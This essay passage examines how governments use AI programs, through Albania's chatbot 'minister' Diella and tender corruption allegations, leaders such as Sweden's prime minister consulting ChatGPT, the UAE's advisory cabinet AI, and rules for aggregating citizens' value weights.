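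A program might also give more weight to the distant future, because it doesn't have to win elections, but how much weight depends on the discount rate somebody chooses for it. This is the fixed percentage by which economists reduce a future sum for every year of waiting, so that they can compare it with money today. Suppose a flood wall would cost €100 million now and prevent €400 million of damage in fifty years. The prevented damage is worth about €149 million today at a rate of 2% a year, which justifies building the wall, but only about €56 million at 4%, which doesn't. Choosing the rate is partly a decision about how much people fifty years from now should count.

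A legislature could still set a low discount rate by law, which would make it harder for the next minister to neglect the future. Britain handles inflation in a similar way. The government sets a target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it expects will meet it. The bank can resist pressure for a boom before an election, but elected politicians choose its goal.

### Albania's virtual minister

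Governments can use a program to advise them, to administer criteria that people have set, or to set the criteria. Albania promised to use one for the second purpose, administration.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. That September Rama presented it as a minister, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who later sued the government, saying she had never agreed to this use. It was to decide all public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free", according to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*.

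Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that a presidential decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, Diella, and that he gave it the floor in parliament. In its speech, Diella complained that people had called it unconstitutional and said that this had hurt, although Rama had recommended it partly because it had no personal interests.

Diella had probably not decided any tenders by February 2026. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) described it that month as technically still a chatbot and quoted an expert who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. Koha mentions an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions. But the same article describes Diella's assessment of bids as a future step, so it is hard to see what those improvements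 could have been.

In December 2025 an Albanian court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

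These remain allegations, but this kind of corruption would be possible even if a program scored the bids correctly. A program can't score a bid from a firm that has been frightened into withdrawing. The official who writes the tender can require experience that only his cousin's firm has, or give the most weight to whatever that firm does best, and the program will apply those criteria exactly. Whoever maintains the program may also be able to alter it. Automatic scoring protects only one stage of the process, and it could make the whole process look cleaner than it is.

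By November 2026 the government's plans were more modest. Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that firms would not have to gather papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. He said that losing bidders could check every page by hand and that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, still lists the use of AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of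 the following year.

If Albania keeps its promise of manual checks, it will meet much of Danaher's demand, at least for bidders who can afford to do the checking. The risk analysis needs the most attention, because an official who sees a firm flagged as risky might reject it before anyone compares prices, and the record would show that a person had decided.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

Top government officials use AI most often for advice, which is also the use that outsiders find hardest to observe. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT.

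The objection that voters did not elect a chatbot applies equally to a prime minister's speechwriters, and a prime minister who consults nobody would be worse. The objection is more convincing if the chatbot's answer settles the matter. A recommendation on whether to install street cameras depends on how much weight is given to safety and to liberty, and the prime minister never sees the weights behind the chatbot's answer. The Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson's two questions, what others have done and whether to think the opposite, are safer because they give him information and objections and leave the weighing to him.

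A blogger on Oxford's Practical Ethics site defends relying on other people's moral judgment. He defers on many moral questions to people who are better informed than he is and broadly share his outlook, and he does "spot tests", working through their reasoning to see whether he agrees. He warns that this gets harder with machines as their methods become more complicated and less intuitive. A leader could test a chatbot's advice the same way, but she would be checking its written reasons, which may not be what produced the advice.

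Human advisers make different mistakes, so one government may resist a bad idea that another accepts. If many governments consult the same few models, they could all receive the same bad advice at once, and no single leader can fix this problem.

The United Arab Emirates went further and announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. An advisory member cannot vote on decisions, but ministers may be reluctant to reject its advice if they expect to be blamed when things go wrong.

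### Letting a program choose the goals

Hardly anyone in politics has proposed that a program should set a government's goals. Victor Miller came close in 2024, when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He lost heavily, which is some evidence about acceptance in one city. But even a landslide win wouldn't have shown that voters had good reason to accept VIC's priorities, because they had no reliable way of knowing those priorities in advance.

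Moor's ban on computers choosing basic goals and values would rule out VIC. If Johnson is right that nobody can keep values out of computer decisions, the ban could rule out less ambitious systems too. A program might respect the ban by finding out how much weight citizens give to different values and using those weights. This is democratic in many ways, but the program still needs a rule for combining the citizens' answers.

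Suppose three citizens give safety weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.6, so a program that averages the weights chooses the cameras. But the first two citizens' weights are below the 0.56 needed to favor cameras, so the patrol officers would win a vote by two to one. Averaging gives people with extreme views more influence and encourages them to exaggerate, while majority voting ignores how strongly the third citizen feels. Both rules have respectable defenders, and choosing between them means deciding whose priorities prevail when citizens disagree. If a legislature makes that choice and adopts averaging, the two citizens who opposed the cameras at least know which legislators to vote against.
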